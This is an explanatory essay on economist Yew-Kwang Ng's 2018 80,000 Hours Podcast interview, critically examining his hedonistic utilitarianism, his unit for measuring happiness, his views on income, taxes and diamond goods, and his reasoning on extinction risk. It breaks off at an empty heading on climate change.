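# Yew-Kwang Ng's 2018 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast: happiness, human survival and animal welfare

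## The interview, its guest and his view that only happiness matters

Yew-Kwang Ng is a Malaysian-Australian economist who has worked mainly on welfare economics, the study of which policies or states of society are better for people. He is also a hedonistic utilitarian, meaning he believes the right act or policy is the one that produces the most total happiness for everyone affected. He counts animals and people not yet born among those affected. On 26 July 2018 he was the guest on episode 38 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do good, and is part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others.

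Wiblin and Harris (2018) published the conversation as *Yew-Kwang Ng on ethics and how to create a much happier world*, with a transcript and a guide to Ng's papers. Rob Wiblin, the host, opened by crediting Ng with "a large fraction of the central ideas in effective altruism", which he said Ng had reached independently and many years before the movement did.

Wiblin gave his reasons in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Wiblin interviews Yew-Kwang Ng*. He listed a 1995 paper on the suffering of wild animals, perhaps the first analytical one, and a paper from the early 1990s on the importance of preventing human extinction. He also listed a theoretical basis for comparing one person's happiness with another's, and Ng's advocacy of direct brain stimulation as a substitute for drugs. Wiblin thought Ng had worked out alone about half of what is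 distinctive in effective altruist thinking. He was sad that this was so little appreciated, "even by people building on his work today", so he made the episode's guide to Ng's publications. When Wiblin said in the interview that Ng had been talking about these things for 50 years, Ng corrected the figure to about 30.

### From revolutionary to economist

Ng grew up in Malaya, then a British colony, as the seventh child of a small businessman with left-wing views. He told Wiblin that his father secretly gave money to the Communist Party, which he knew from seeing a man hand over a receipt. Most evenings his father put chairs out in front of the shop and talked politics with the neighbours. At high school Ng wanted to become a revolutionary. He preferred physics, mathematics and philosophy, but chose economics because he thought it more useful for building a communist society that would help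 the poor.

Studying economics and events in China changed his mind, and he gave the two influences roughly equal weight. His siblings in China wrote to him about the hunger that followed the Great Leap Forward and about the Cultural Revolution, and he watched them lose faith in the government. Some of his fellow students joined the communist guerrillas, and some of them died. Ng left for Australia in 1967, and he told Wiblin he could not rule out that he would have taken up arms if he had stayed. After Deng Xiaoping began opening up China's economy in December 1978, Ng wrote hundreds of articles for the Chinese-language press, at first mostly in support of the reforms. He saw no evidence that his articles had influenced policy.

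Wiblin's introduction placed all this work "in Singapore", which is mostly wrong. According to Ng's *Curriculum Vitae* (2017), he took his first degree in Singapore in 1966 and his doctorate at Sydney in 1971, taught at the University of New England in Australia, and then worked at Monash University in Melbourne from 1974 to 2012. He moved to Nanyang Technological University in Singapore only in January 2013. Apart from visiting posts in Singapore and elsewhere, he was based in Australia when he wrote his early papers on happiness, extinction and animals. This has some bearing on how independent he was, because Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who did much to inspire effective altruism, taught at Monash from 1977 to 1999.

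### Old and new welfare economics

A Chinese newspaper once described Ng as the representative of the new welfare economics. This amused him because he regards his view as "very old".

In the old welfare economics, the best policy is the one with the highest total happiness, found by adding up a number for each person. This requires a cardinal measure, which gives the size of differences and not just a ranking. It also requires interpersonal comparison, which means judging whether one person's gain in happiness is larger than another's loss. In the 1930s most economists gave up both. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng traces the change to Lionel Robbins, who argued that such comparisons have no place in a science because nobody can see into another mind. Economists kept the word "utility" but used it only to record a ranking, so saying that a person has more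 utility in situation x than in situation y now meant that the person prefers x.

With rankings alone, an economist can still apply the Pareto principle, by which a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. But if a policy makes Xander better off and Yasmin worse off, the economist cannot compare his gain with her loss. Almost every real policy is like this, because in a large society almost every change in taxes or interest rates hurts somebody. Ng's starkest case is a change that makes a few very rich people slightly richer and most other people much poorer, which an economist using rankings alone cannot call bad.

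Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way around this in 1939. A change would count as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. But unless the winners actually pay, the losers still lose, and anyone who calls the result better is weighing some people's gains against other people's losses. Ng says economists need such comparisons as soon as they recommend something, though they can work out how a price responds to supply and demand without them.

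He also thinks the profession has been returning to the study of happiness. Richard Easterlin published the first paper by an economist on happiness in 1974, Ng followed in 1978, and Ng dates the revival to three papers in the *Economic Journal* in 1997. In one of them, *A case for happiness, cardinalism, and interpersonal comparability*, Ng (1997) attacked his colleagues' preference for rankings. He pointed out to Wiblin that an economist who reports a country's average happiness is already comparing its inhabitants' happiness.

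### The argument that nothing else has value in itself

To measure how well people are doing overall, Ng adds up their welfare, which he defines as net happiness, or all enjoyment minus all suffering over a period. He counts spiritual pleasures as well as those of the senses. He told Wiblin that happiness needs no justification, because everyone who has felt it knows that it is good. Other things do need justification, as when a student suffers through an exam to get a degree, wants the degree for the work it leads to, and wants the work for the happiness it will bring to someone.

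This gives a reason to value happiness, but it does not rule out that other things are valuable too. Ng argues against that separately in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* (1990). He says that nothing would matter morally in a world that never contained any conscious being. He says the same of a world whose inhabitants could perceive things but could not feel pleasure or pain.

Many people would object that lying is wrong even among such beings. Ng replies with a thought experiment about two worlds. In ours, lies do damage and we call them bad. In the other, people lie to amuse each other, nobody suffers from it, and everyone calls it good. Ng then removes all feeling and all memory of the past from both worlds and adjusts them until they are identical. A person from our world would say that lying is bad in the resulting world, and a person from the other would say that it is good. The same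 act in the same world cannot be both, so Ng concludes that it is neither. He adds that if nothing matters where there are no feelings, whatever matters in our world must matter through its effects on feelings.

Neither move is as conclusive as Ng makes it look. A believer in truthfulness can answer that the visitor from the second world is mistaken about lying. The last step has a larger gap. Ng (2022) repeats it in a shorter form in *Happiness*, and van der Deijl (2022), reviewing the book, uses a comparison with film to show why it does not follow. A film needs pictures, but its soundtrack and the actors' voices also help to make it good. Similarly, perhaps nothing could matter without creatures that feel, but once such creatures exist, their friendships and knowledge may matter too. Ng does concede that nobody can prove a value judgement and that one can only try to make it persuasive.

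Ng used two cases to persuade Wiblin. For thousands of years, he said, people in China believed that a woman must not marry twice, even if her husband died on the wedding night. They thought this was obviously right and saw no need to ask how it affected anyone's happiness. The rule caused great suffering, and reformers overturned it only in the early twentieth century. Ng then asked what comparable belief people hold today. Wiblin guessed the prejudice against drugs that make people happy, but Ng had in mind the sanctity of life, which leads governments to forbid doctors to end the life of a patient who is suffering with no hope of recovery. He said that only one or two countries allowed doctors to do this, but in 2018 the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Colombia and Canada all did.

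The cases are good evidence that a rule can feel self-evident and still be cruel. They are weaker evidence for Ng's position, because people who reject it can condemn both rules just as firmly. A liberal, for example, will say that the widow and the patient had a right to decide for themselves.

### Goals that do not make people happier

Wiblin objected that people knowingly pursue things that will not make them happy, such as having children. Ng answered that in many such choices people accept suffering now for happiness later, or give up their own happiness for that of others. He called the rest irrational. People evolved to want children because wanting them spreads genes, whether or not the children make their parents happy.

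Ng represents a person's preferences, including concern for others, as u = w + av. Here w is the person's own happiness, v is the total happiness of everyone else, and a is the weight the person gives to others, from 0 for a pure egoist to 1 for someone who cares about strangers as much as about himself. A soldier who volunteers for a fatal mission prefers something that lowers his w. Ng accepts that this can be admirable, but he wants society to add up people's w's rather than their u's. The happiness of the people the soldier saves is already in the total, and adding his u would count part of it again. Ng (1999) made the same argument in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* against the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted to add up the preferences people would have if they were well informed.

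This is a good reply for altruistic goals, but it doesn't address someone who wants to prove a theorem or raise a child for its own sake. Ng can only call that person irrational, and since he defines irrationality as choosing against happiness, this assumes what he needs to show. His appeal to evolution is also risky, because he thinks pleasure and pain evolved to help us survive too. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish for children, it should also discredit the wish for pleasure, unless direct experience shows that pleasure is good. In practice, Ng would usually respect preferences for things other than happiness, on liberal grounds.

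### Kant, Sen and Rawls

Immanuel Kant held that some commands, which he called categorical imperatives, bind us regardless of how following them affects anyone's happiness. Ng used the example of the Chinese widow to warn against this view. His 1990 paper does not discuss Kant, but it includes several tests for people who believe in rights that do not depend on welfare. Ng suggests that most people, if repeatedly asked why free speech matters, will end up talking about welfare. He also asks why animals have a right not to be kicked and rocks do not. In his most elaborate test, the Devil offers each person ten more years of life in exchange for becoming sterile. Everyone freely accepts, and humanity is extinct in about a hundred years. Ng argues that anyone who would forbid these contracts does not treat freedom of contract as a basic principle.

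That argument is strong against someone who thinks a right must never be overridden. It is weaker against someone who thinks rights and happiness both count, because that person can forbid the Devil's contracts on the grounds that the loss is so large. Ng called this mixed position "unsustainable" and left his argument against it for another paper.

Amartya Sen, a Nobel laureate in economics, holds that we cannot judge a society by its members' utility alone. Ng (1981), in *Welfarism*, replied that principles such as personal liberty and the ban on torture are persuasive because following them prevents harm in the long run. Sen has also warned that poor and oppressed people may learn to be content with little. Ng can partly answer this because he separates happiness, or how a person feels, from life satisfaction, a judgement that depends on what the person hoped for. Someone whose hopes have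 shrunk may report more satisfaction while enjoying life less, and Ng would count the loss of enjoyment. But if she truly feels as well as before, Ng, unlike Sen, has to say that she has lost nothing. Ng told Wiblin that he valued Sen's practical work, such as the human development index, but had never seen a valid argument against his own view of what ultimately matters, though he admitted that this might sound arrogant.

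A different challenge concerns how happiness is spread. John Rawls proposed that a just society should arrange its inequalities to benefit the worst off. Ng imagines a mother of five who can choose between happiness levels of (10, 10, 10, 10, 9) and (900, 900, 900, 900, 8) for her children. Rawls's principle would favor the first because its lowest figure is higher, but no sane mother would choose it. Van der Deijl points out that Rawls meant his principle for designing institutions, not for choices like this one, and that Ng leaves out the more plausible rival view, which gives extra weight to gains for the worse off but not all the weight. A mother who held this view would also choose the 900s, so the example gives no reason to prefer Ng's plain sum over it.

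### Rights and oppressive governments

Wiblin asked whether a government might use such views to oppress people while claiming to improve their welfare. Ng took the worry seriously and said that he insists on utilitarianism only in moral philosophy. In politics, he wants laws, freedom, autonomy and democracy because they protect happiness over the long term. Violating a right might add 10 units of happiness now but lose 1,000 later. Ng had gone further in 1990, when he wrote that it may be best to treat rights as if they were sacred. He also noted that suspending one right weakens people's respect for the others, and that this harm should be included in the calculation.

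The reply is consistent, and most of the time it would lead Ng to defend the same freedoms as a liberal. But it depends on a forecast of the general welfare, and an oppressive government will make its own. In the same paper Ng allows that even basic liberties may have to be suspended where keeping them would be disastrous for the general welfare. A ruler who wants to suspend them will say that keeping them would be disastrous. People who believe in rights for their own sake can refuse without disputing the forecast, but Ng would have to dispute it or rely on a public that has learned to treat the rights as sacred.

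### Do careful thinkers converge?

Wiblin opened by asking whether anyone who thinks seriously about maximising welfare will arrive at the same topics: poverty, animals and the survival of civilisation. Ng thought so, at least to some extent. Wiblin and Harris wrote on the episode page that if careful researchers do converge, Ng's less popular ideas, such as brain stimulation, may turn out to be as prescient as the rest.

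Agreement of this kind is good evidence only if the two sides worked independently, nobody chose Ng as a guest because he agreed, and the conclusions were not already contained in their shared assumptions.

Ng could not have copied the effective altruism movement, which he said began about nine years before the interview, long after most of the papers in question. But he and the movement share a source in Peter Singer. Ng and Singer first wrote together in 1981. *An argument for utilitarianism* (Ng and Singer 1990) defended a proof that Ng had first published in 1975, and Singer commented on a draft of Ng's other 1990 paper. Ng was a utilitarian before any of this, so Singer did not convert him, but they took part in the same discussions. Ng may also have influenced the movement. The EA Forum, its online discussion site, calls him "a figure of central importance in the history of effective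 altruism", and Wiblin's email mentions people who build on his work.

The choice of guest is a bigger problem, because Wiblin invited Ng for having reached the movement's conclusions early. Sen has thought about welfare for as long and as carefully, and reached different conclusions. A fair test would start with a list of welfare economists from the 1970s, chosen without regard to their views, and count how many went on to write about extinction or wild animals. Ng's impression was that most economists had not paid enough attention to his argument about extinction.

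Ng described himself as "a born utilitarian" in a 2019 interview with Kaye, in *The Moral Limits of Markets*. He remembered arguing at about the age of six that society should aim at happiness for all, and joked that he must be a reincarnation of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. A person who starts by counting all happiness equally, whoever feels it and whenever, can easily come to care about animals and future generations. Many effective altruists start with similar assumptions. Ng's case is therefore fair evidence for the narrow claim in Wiblin's question, that people who already want to maximise welfare tend to find these topics. Better evidence that we should maximise happiness would come from people who began with Kant's view or Sen's and changed their minds.

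## Measuring happiness, and what it implies for income and taxes

Anyone who wants to maximise happiness has to add it up, and the total means little unless everyone's happiness is measured in the same unit. Most surveys ask people to rate themselves from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100 and let them decide what the numbers mean. Ng told Wiblin and Harris that Wiblin might rate his own happiness at 60 and Ng might rate his at 90, but Wiblin could still be the happier of the two. Someone who reserves 90 for the best day of her life may give a 60 to a week that her neighbour would rate at 90.

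The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* lists three possible problems with such surveys. People may use the same number for different feelings, the step from 3 to 4 may be smaller than the step from 7 to 8, and nobody knows where on the scale unhappiness ends and happiness begins. Ng's unit is meant to deal with the first two. He handles the third by asking people directly whether their happiness outweighs their unhappiness.

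### The smallest step a person can feel

Ng starts from the fact that people cannot notice very small differences. You may prefer two spoons of sugar in your coffee to one and a half, but you cannot taste the difference between 2 spoons and 1.9999. He bases his unit of happiness on the just perceptible increment, the smallest rise in happiness a person can feel. Because feelings take time, the full unit is one such increment lasting the shortest interval a person can notice.

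In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that these smallest steps are equal for everybody, but he thought this was a first principle that nobody could prove. Ng derived it in *Bentham or Bergson?* (1975) from an axiom he called Weak Majority Preference, which is "weak" in that accepting it commits a person to little. The axiom is that if at least half of society prefers X to Y, and nobody prefers Y to X, then society should prefer X. When the number of people is odd, one person short of a majority is enough, as long as at least one other person is no worse off.

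Suppose society consists of Ann and Ben. A change raises Ann's happiness by one increment and lowers Ben's by 0.99 of an increment. Ann prefers the change and Ben notices nothing, so by the axiom society should prefer it too. The same is true if Ann and Ben swap places. Now suppose Ann's happiness counted 1.1 times as much as Ben's. A loss of 0.99 for Ann would then count as 1.089, which is more than Ben's gain of 1, so society would have to reject a change that it should accept under the axiom. Any other unequal weights fail in the same way if the unnoticed loss is close enough to a full increment, so Ann and Ben must have equal weights.

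For larger groups, Ng and Singer also assume that a tiny change in someone's happiness does not make social welfare jump. If half the people gain slightly more than one increment and the rest lose slightly less than one, society is better off. If half gain slightly less than one increment, which is too little to notice, and the rest lose slightly more than one, society is worse off. So if half gain exactly one increment and the rest lose exactly one, social welfare must stay the same.

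With 100 people this does not yet allow a comparison of two individuals, because the axiom needs 50 people on the winning side. Ng gets around this by making two changes in a row and exchanging members between the halves:

| | Person 1 | Persons 2–50 | Persons 51–99 | Person 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

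In each change, 50 people gain one increment and 50 lose one, so neither change affects social welfare. Together, the changes move two increments from person 100 to person 1 and leave everyone else's happiness the same. The same argument applies to any other pair. Moving happiness from one person to another therefore does not change social welfare, which depends only on the total.

### What the axiom takes for granted

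The steps are valid, so a critic has to reject the axiom. It applies regardless of who is already happy. Under the axiom, society improves if the happiest 50 people gain one increment each and the most miserable 50 each lose 0.99. People who give extra weight to the worse off will deny this, and they have no reason to accept the axiom.

In a 2024 article defending his proof, Ng replies that they are discounting twice. A dollar buys more happiness for a poor person than for a rich one. If we measure in happiness, the figures already include that difference, and giving the poor person's happiness extra weight counts it again. This double counting probably explains part of the intuition. But someone can understand the difference between money and happiness and still think that relieving misery matters more than adding to bliss.

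The axiom also allows unnoticed losses to build up. Suppose the 50 gainers each gain one increment, the 50 losers each lose 0.9, and this happens ten times. The losers are now nine increments down, which they can feel. Ng counts those nine increments in full, and he approves of the result because the gainers are ten up. But the axiom looked harmless because nobody objected to a single change, whereas half of society would object to all ten together. A critic who rejects the result must give up the axiom or deny that a series of improvements is always an improvement.

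*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) raises a similar problem. Everyone gives one cent to the same person, nobody misses the cent, and the recipient becomes rich. Argenziano and Gilboa do not think society should have to approve. Ng answers that his axiom doesn't apply because it requires half the people to notice a gain, and only the recipient does. He does accept the scheme for two people if one notices the extra cent, the other doesn't miss it, and the transfer has no other costs.

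Argenziano and Gilboa reach nearly the same result as Ng in a different way. They assume that if a change affects only one person's goods, society should prefer it exactly when that person does. They call their result "weighted" because they let each person's happiness have its own scale, then divide by that person's smallest noticeable step. Ng points out that this is the same as measuring happiness in these steps and giving everyone equal weight. Their assumption is easier to accept than his, but only if people care about nothing except their own goods. It would fail if a neighbour's new car made you less happy, and Ng's views on tax depend on people being affected in this way.

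### Sensitive people and reserved people

Wiblin asked whether some people might be better at noticing changes in their own happiness. Ng agreed that people differ in how well they detect things like sugar, and that Wiblin might taste a single grain when he could not. But he said this is a difference in tasting. Once two people each feel just a little happier, he gives both feelings the same moral weight.

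Argenziano and Gilboa see the differences in sensitivity as useful. Most people would reserve the nearest parking space for a disabled driver because that driver notices every extra hundred metres between the car and the door, while another driver may not.

In a harder case, two people drink the same coffee, but one can distinguish 10 steps between neutral and her greatest enjoyment, while the other can distinguish 100. Ng would say that the second gets ten times as much happiness. But perhaps both feel the same range of pleasure and the second divides it more finely. They would make the same choices either way, so we can't learn from their choices which is true. The axiom gives us a reason to treat the steps as equal when we make policy, but it doesn't show that they feel equally large.

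Ng also admits that what people report can differ from what they feel. Someone from a reserved culture may mention a change in feeling only when it is large, so he would not treat the smallest change she reports as equal to the smallest change someone else reports. This protects the theory, but researchers still have to work out how much a person feels from what she says.

Wiblin also wondered whether the pleasure of eating and the pleasure of a good relationship belong on one scale. Ng said that they feel different but that we can still say which is greater, as when someone compares a minute of looking at a nice picture with a cup of juice. He argued that pleasure and pain evolved to guide choices that help an animal survive, and that an animal choosing between food and safety needs to weigh one against the other. This is a good reason to expect some common ranking, but a weaker reason to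 expect a single quantity of feeling, because a brain could rank its options without adding up pleasures, and Ng thinks that what we choose often differs from what makes us happy.

### Forty-one students in Beijing

In *Happiness Surveys* (1996), Ng tried the unit on 41 graduate students, most of them in economics, attending a training class at the People's University of China in 1993. He explained the method for about an hour, then gave them two days to fill in an anonymous questionnaire and paid each of them about $2.50 for it.

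The students first chose a food or drink they moderately liked and estimated how many units of happiness one serving gave them. Ng's example was a cup of coffee that takes 50 seconds to drink. If the pleasure averages two increments and the shortest noticeable interval is half a second, the cup gives 2 × 100 = 200 units. The students' answers averaged 413, with a standard deviation of 514. Using their serving as the unit, they then estimated that an average week contained 653 servings' worth of happiness and 398 servings' worth of unhappiness.

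When asked to describe the past year in words, 26 of the 41 students ticked "not too happy" or "not happy". But when Ng asked them to compare their total happiness with their total unhappiness, 11 of those 26 reported more happiness. The average ratio of happiness to unhappiness for the whole class was 1.74, and it rose to 1.93 after the students had gone through their pleasures and pains in detail. About half thought the second figure was more accurate, and about a tenth preferred the first. A survey that used only the verbal descriptions would have made the class seem much less happy.

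The results for the unit itself are less encouraging. The students guessed how many increments they felt, and nobody checked the guesses against repeated tests of what they could notice. The large spread in answers to the coffee question may reflect differences in enjoyment or in how people count. One student valued falling in love at 30 million units a week, which alone raised the class average for an improved relationship from about 38,000 to 787,000. Ng called the survey exploratory and said a proper measure would still need to pass the usual tests of reliability and validity.

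He had described a better method in the same paper. A researcher would measure the difference between two ice creams by careful repeated tests, and then use gambles to measure larger differences. If the difference is 10 units, and a person would accept a risk of up to 1% of some misfortune to get the better ice cream instead of the worse one, then the misfortune must be about 1,000 units worse than having the better ice cream. The method would be slow, and it relies on people weighing small risks sensibly, which they often fail to do.

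Researchers and governments still mostly use simple ratings. *A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper from Oxford, argues that researchers can reasonably treat the steps on a 0–10 scale as equal for now, and could in theory correct statistically for any unevenness. If that is right, national averages can be useful without Ng's unit. Ng (2008), in *Happiness studies*, recommends the unit but also advises researchers to mark the neutral point on their scales and allow for uneven steps.

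### Does more income make people happier?

Ng thinks income matters a great deal to people who are hungry. Once a society is comfortable, he told Wiblin, more income adds only a little to its happiness, because much of what people enjoy about a high income is having more than others (the relative income effect). Nobody gains that advantage when everyone gets richer at the same rate.

Richard Easterlin's 1974 paper, which started the debate, reported two findings that seemed hard to reconcile. In the United States in 1970, 56% of people in the top income group said they were very happy, compared with 29% in the bottom group. But as the whole country got richer, the share of all Americans who said so rose from 39% in 1946 to 53% in 1957 and then fell back to 43% in 1970. Both findings would make sense if happiness depended on how a person's income compared with other people's.

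Some studies test that explanation directly. Erzo Luttmer (2005) matched Americans' reported happiness with average earnings in their area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy, and a rise in the neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. John Knight and colleagues (2009) found that relative income also mattered in rural China, where most people compared themselves with others in their own village. Ng cited research of this kind to argue that the relative effect is larger than the absolute one even among the poor.

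His Beijing students gave mixed answers to a similar question. 51% said a 20% rise in consumption would greatly increase their happiness if only they received it, and 21% said it would if everyone in the world did. Ng took this as a sign of a strong relative income effect. But on average the same students expected to lose about 24,000 units a week from a 20% fall that affected only them, and 51,000 from one that affected the whole world, even though a worldwide fall would leave their relative position unchanged. They may have been thinking of other people's suffering, or a few extreme answers may have distorted the averages.

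Newer research has weakened the claim that extra income stops helping individuals. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily feelings stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) used 1.7 million reports that 33,000 employed Americans made on their phones during the day, and found no such limit. Happiness kept rising by about the same amount with each doubling of income. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data and found that happiness levelled off, at around $100,000, only among the least happy fifth. In 2024 Killingsworth reported that very wealthy people were happier still.

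A logarithmic curve fits part of what Ng says. On such a curve, an extra $10,000 does about eight times as much for someone earning $20,000 as for someone earning $200,000. The effect is also small. In the 2023 paper, the gap in median happiness between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 is about five points out of 100. But the curve compares richer and poorer people in the same country, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if everyone's income rose.

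To answer that, researchers have to compare whole countries. Using data on many more countries than Easterlin had, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, with satisfaction again rising with the logarithm of income. Easterlin and colleagues (2010) replied that what matters is change over time, and that countries whose economies grew faster over a decade or longer did not become happier faster. The two sides still disagree about how to interpret the long-run trends. Ng's claim that growth brings rich societies little happiness is therefore plausible but unsettled. The stronger claim that it brings none does not follow from the relative income studies.

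Ng wants governments to judge their success by more than GDP. In 2008 he proposed the Environmentally Responsible Happy Nation Index, which credits a country for the happiness and length of its people's lives and accounts for the environmental damage it does to others and to the future. The measurement problem discussed above also affects this index. If people in two countries use the happiness scale differently, the country whose people give higher ratings for the same level of happiness will score better.

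### Why Ng thinks taxes cost less than economists say

Most economists think that raising $100 million in tax costs society about $130 million. The extra $30 million, called the excess burden, comes from useful work and trade that people give up because of the tax. Ng told Wiblin that this estimate assumes people earn and consume the right amount without taxes. He thinks they earn and consume too much, because they ignore the pollution they cause and the effect of their spending on people who compare themselves with them. Ng (1997) gives the example of parents who feel they have to buy their child an expensive birthday present because all the child's schoolmates get one.

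Suppose a woman can earn $100 for an extra shift and values her free time at $80. She takes the shift and gains $20. But if her extra spending does $30 of harm to other people, society is $10 worse off. With a 30% tax, she would keep $70, so she would stay at home. The standard estimate counts her lost $20 as a cost of the tax, while Ng counts a gain of $10.

The case for the tax in this example depends on the harm being as large as $30. If it were only $5, the shift would be worth $15 to society, and the tax would prevent that gain. Ng suggested that a combined tax of 30% or even 40% on income and consumption might only correct the excess, but he gave Wiblin no calculation for that range. An income tax is also a clumsy way to reduce pollution, because someone who installs solar panels pays the same rate as someone who burns coal. Relative income is the better argument for an income tax,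 since almost any kind of earning can put a person ahead of others.

Ng cares about the poor but would not favour them in every project. Suppose a road would make the rich $8 million better off and the poor $5 million worse off. Ng would build it, then tax the rich $7 million more and give the poor $6 million, with $1 million lost in the transfer. Both groups would end up $1 million better off than without the road, but only if the government makes the transfer. If it does not, the poor lose $5 million, and the plan has the same weakness as the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test.

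### Diamonds

Ng says that some taxes impose no burden. People buy diamonds largely because they are expensive, since cubic zirconia looks the same and costs a fraction of the price. He calls such products "diamond goods".

Suppose a man wants to give his fiancée a $10,000 ring. At $5,000 a carat, he buys a two-carat diamond. If the government adds a tax of $5,000 a carat, the price doubles and he buys one carat instead. He still spends $10,000 and she still gets a $10,000 ring, but the government now has $5,000 to spend and society saves the labour of mining the second carat.

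The example works only if both of them care about the stone's price and not its size. Mine owners would lose sales, and buyers might switch to an untaxed luxury. Ng also distinguishes diamond goods from conspicuous consumption, which people use to show off their wealth. A man who keeps gold bars in a safe values them for what they are worth, even if nobody else sees them.

### Would high taxes slow innovation?

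Wiblin accepted that high taxes might do little harm to people alive today if much of their spending is competitive, but he worried that they would harm future generations by reducing innovation and growth. Ng replied that the effect depends on how the government spends the money. He said that spending it on an unjust war would be worse than leaving it with taxpayers, but that funding universities and research would speed up science. He expected both to get more money if public spending rose.

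This answers only half the objection. Public money can pay for discoveries, but companies turn many of them into useful products, and high taxes reduce the reward for doing so. Ng could add that slower growth matters less if income does little for happiness in rich countries. That would be a fair reply about bigger cars and houses, but not about new medicines, which help people even if their neighbours have them too.

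## Preventing extinction and raising happiness by technology

Slower growth would leave future people poorer, but Ng worries more that they may never exist. In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, Ng (1991) asked how much humanity should give up to reduce the risk of its own destruction. He was thinking of decisions about nuclear power, the environment and genetic engineering. The answer depends on how much happiness the future is likely to hold, so he worked that out first.

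### What the future is worth

Ng gives a year of happiness in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of happiness now, and then multiplies it by the chance that humanity survives until then. He calls the sum over all future years expected welfare. He told Wiblin and Harris that discounting for the risk of extinction is impartial because it reflects only doubt about whether future people will exist.

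As an illustration, suppose humanity enjoys one unit of welfare each year it survives and faces a constant 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. Expected welfare is then 0.999 units next year and 0.37 units in the year ten centuries from now. The total over all future years is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000 years of present welfare. Halving the risk to 0.05% doubles the total to 2,000. If people gave up 1% of their happiness every year to halve the risk, the expected total would still be 1,980.

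This gain depends on the risk staying lower. If people remove the whole risk for one year and it then returns to 0.1%, they gain 0.1% of 1,000 units, or one unit. The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if the risk is constant, removing it for one century is worth only one century of welfare. For protection now to be worth much more, either its effects must last or the world must become safer later. In 1991 Ng saw no strong reason to think the present was more dangerous than the distant future. By 2018 he had moved towards the opposite view and told Wiblin that this century and possibly the next are the critical ones, which by his own method makes protection now far more valuable.

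Ng's own guess in 1991 was an extinction risk of about 0.01% a year, which implies an expected future of 10,000 years. Ng (2010), in *Consumption tradeoff vs. catastrophes avoidance*, supported a rate this low by pointing out that vertebrate species last two to four million years on average. That record is weak evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, and as Ng concedes, only survivors can look back on such a record. His guess is also hard to reconcile with his remarks to Wiblin on climate change, where he mentioned extinction risks of 20%, 10% and 1%. Even a 1% risk over a century is about 0.01% a year, which would leave no room in his estimate for other causes of extinction. The two views are consistent only if the low figure assumes that the world controls its emissions.

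### Is it a loss if people never exist?

Ng's work on population explains why he rejects the view that extinction harms only the people alive when it happens. Even someone who accepts all this arithmetic could hold that view. The philosopher Derek Parfit had looked for a "Theory X" that would determine how many people there should be without leading to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. In a 1989 paper, which the episode page dates to 1987, Ng argued that no such theory exists if we accept two modest principles.

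Suppose a million people each have a welfare of 100, and a billion more people then come into existence with a welfare of 1 each, making nobody worse off. By the first principle, adding these happy people is an improvement. If everyone then has a welfare of 1.1 instead, the total rises slightly and everyone is equal, so by the second principle this is better again. The two principles therefore imply that a billion lives barely worth living are better than the original million.

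Ng accepts the conclusion as a matter of pure morality, though he allows people to favour their own welfare and refuse to live by it. He therefore counts each happy future life as a gain and its absence as a loss. Anyone who rejects this view on the grounds that nobody is worse off for never having existed will consider extinction much less bad than he does.

### Why Ng would not spend everything

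If expected welfare were infinite, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh any finite sacrifice. Humanity would then have to be what Ng calls "extremely cautious" and refuse anything that might threaten its survival, however great the benefit. This would apply even to a selfish generation that gave future happiness a thousandth of the weight of its own, because a thousandth of infinity is still infinite.

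Ng argues that total expected welfare is finite. With a constant risk of extinction, it becomes infinite only if welfare keeps growing at least as fast as the risk reduces our chance of survival. Population cannot keep growing like this. If it grew by 1% a year for 20,000 years, human bodies would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light years. In twice the time, spaceships travelling at the speed of light could reach eight times as much matter, but the population's growth factor would be squared. Each person's happiness has a limit too, because a brain can feel only so much. Ng allows that genetic engineering might raise happiness a trillionfold, but eventually this would require bigger brains and more matter.

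The argument fails if the yearly risk can fall quickly enough towards zero, because even a constant level of welfare adds up to infinity if it has a chance of lasting forever. Ng answers that the sun, and perhaps the universe, will run down, though he admits that nobody knows whether the universe will.

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman published a result he called the dismal theorem, which raises the same problem for climate change. Scientists have little data on extreme warming, so they cannot assume that the chance of a disaster falls quickly as the disaster gets worse. Weitzman also used a formula in which welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. These assumptions make the expected loss infinite, which implies that people today should give up everything they consume to reduce it. The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under such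 special assumptions. By the same reasoning, society should pay almost anything to remove a tiny risk from asteroids.

In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, the written version of a lecture he gave at Oxford, Ng (2018) rejects the formula for welfare because people can suffer only so much, so the loss must be finite. He also pointed out in 2010 that people who gave up all their consumption would die and leave no descendants.

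But a finite number can still be enormous. Ng cites Carl Sagan's estimate that the future could hold 500 trillion human lives. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 500 million lives. Ng told Wiblin and Harris that people should spend a lot on reducing this risk but have no duty to live at bare survival level. Finiteness alone does not show that they have no such duty. A better reason is that more money may achieve little once the most useful projects run out. Wiblin added that a large fall in incomes could create new dangers. He also asked what share of world income Ng would spend, but Ng gave no figure.

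### Climate change and the Stern Review

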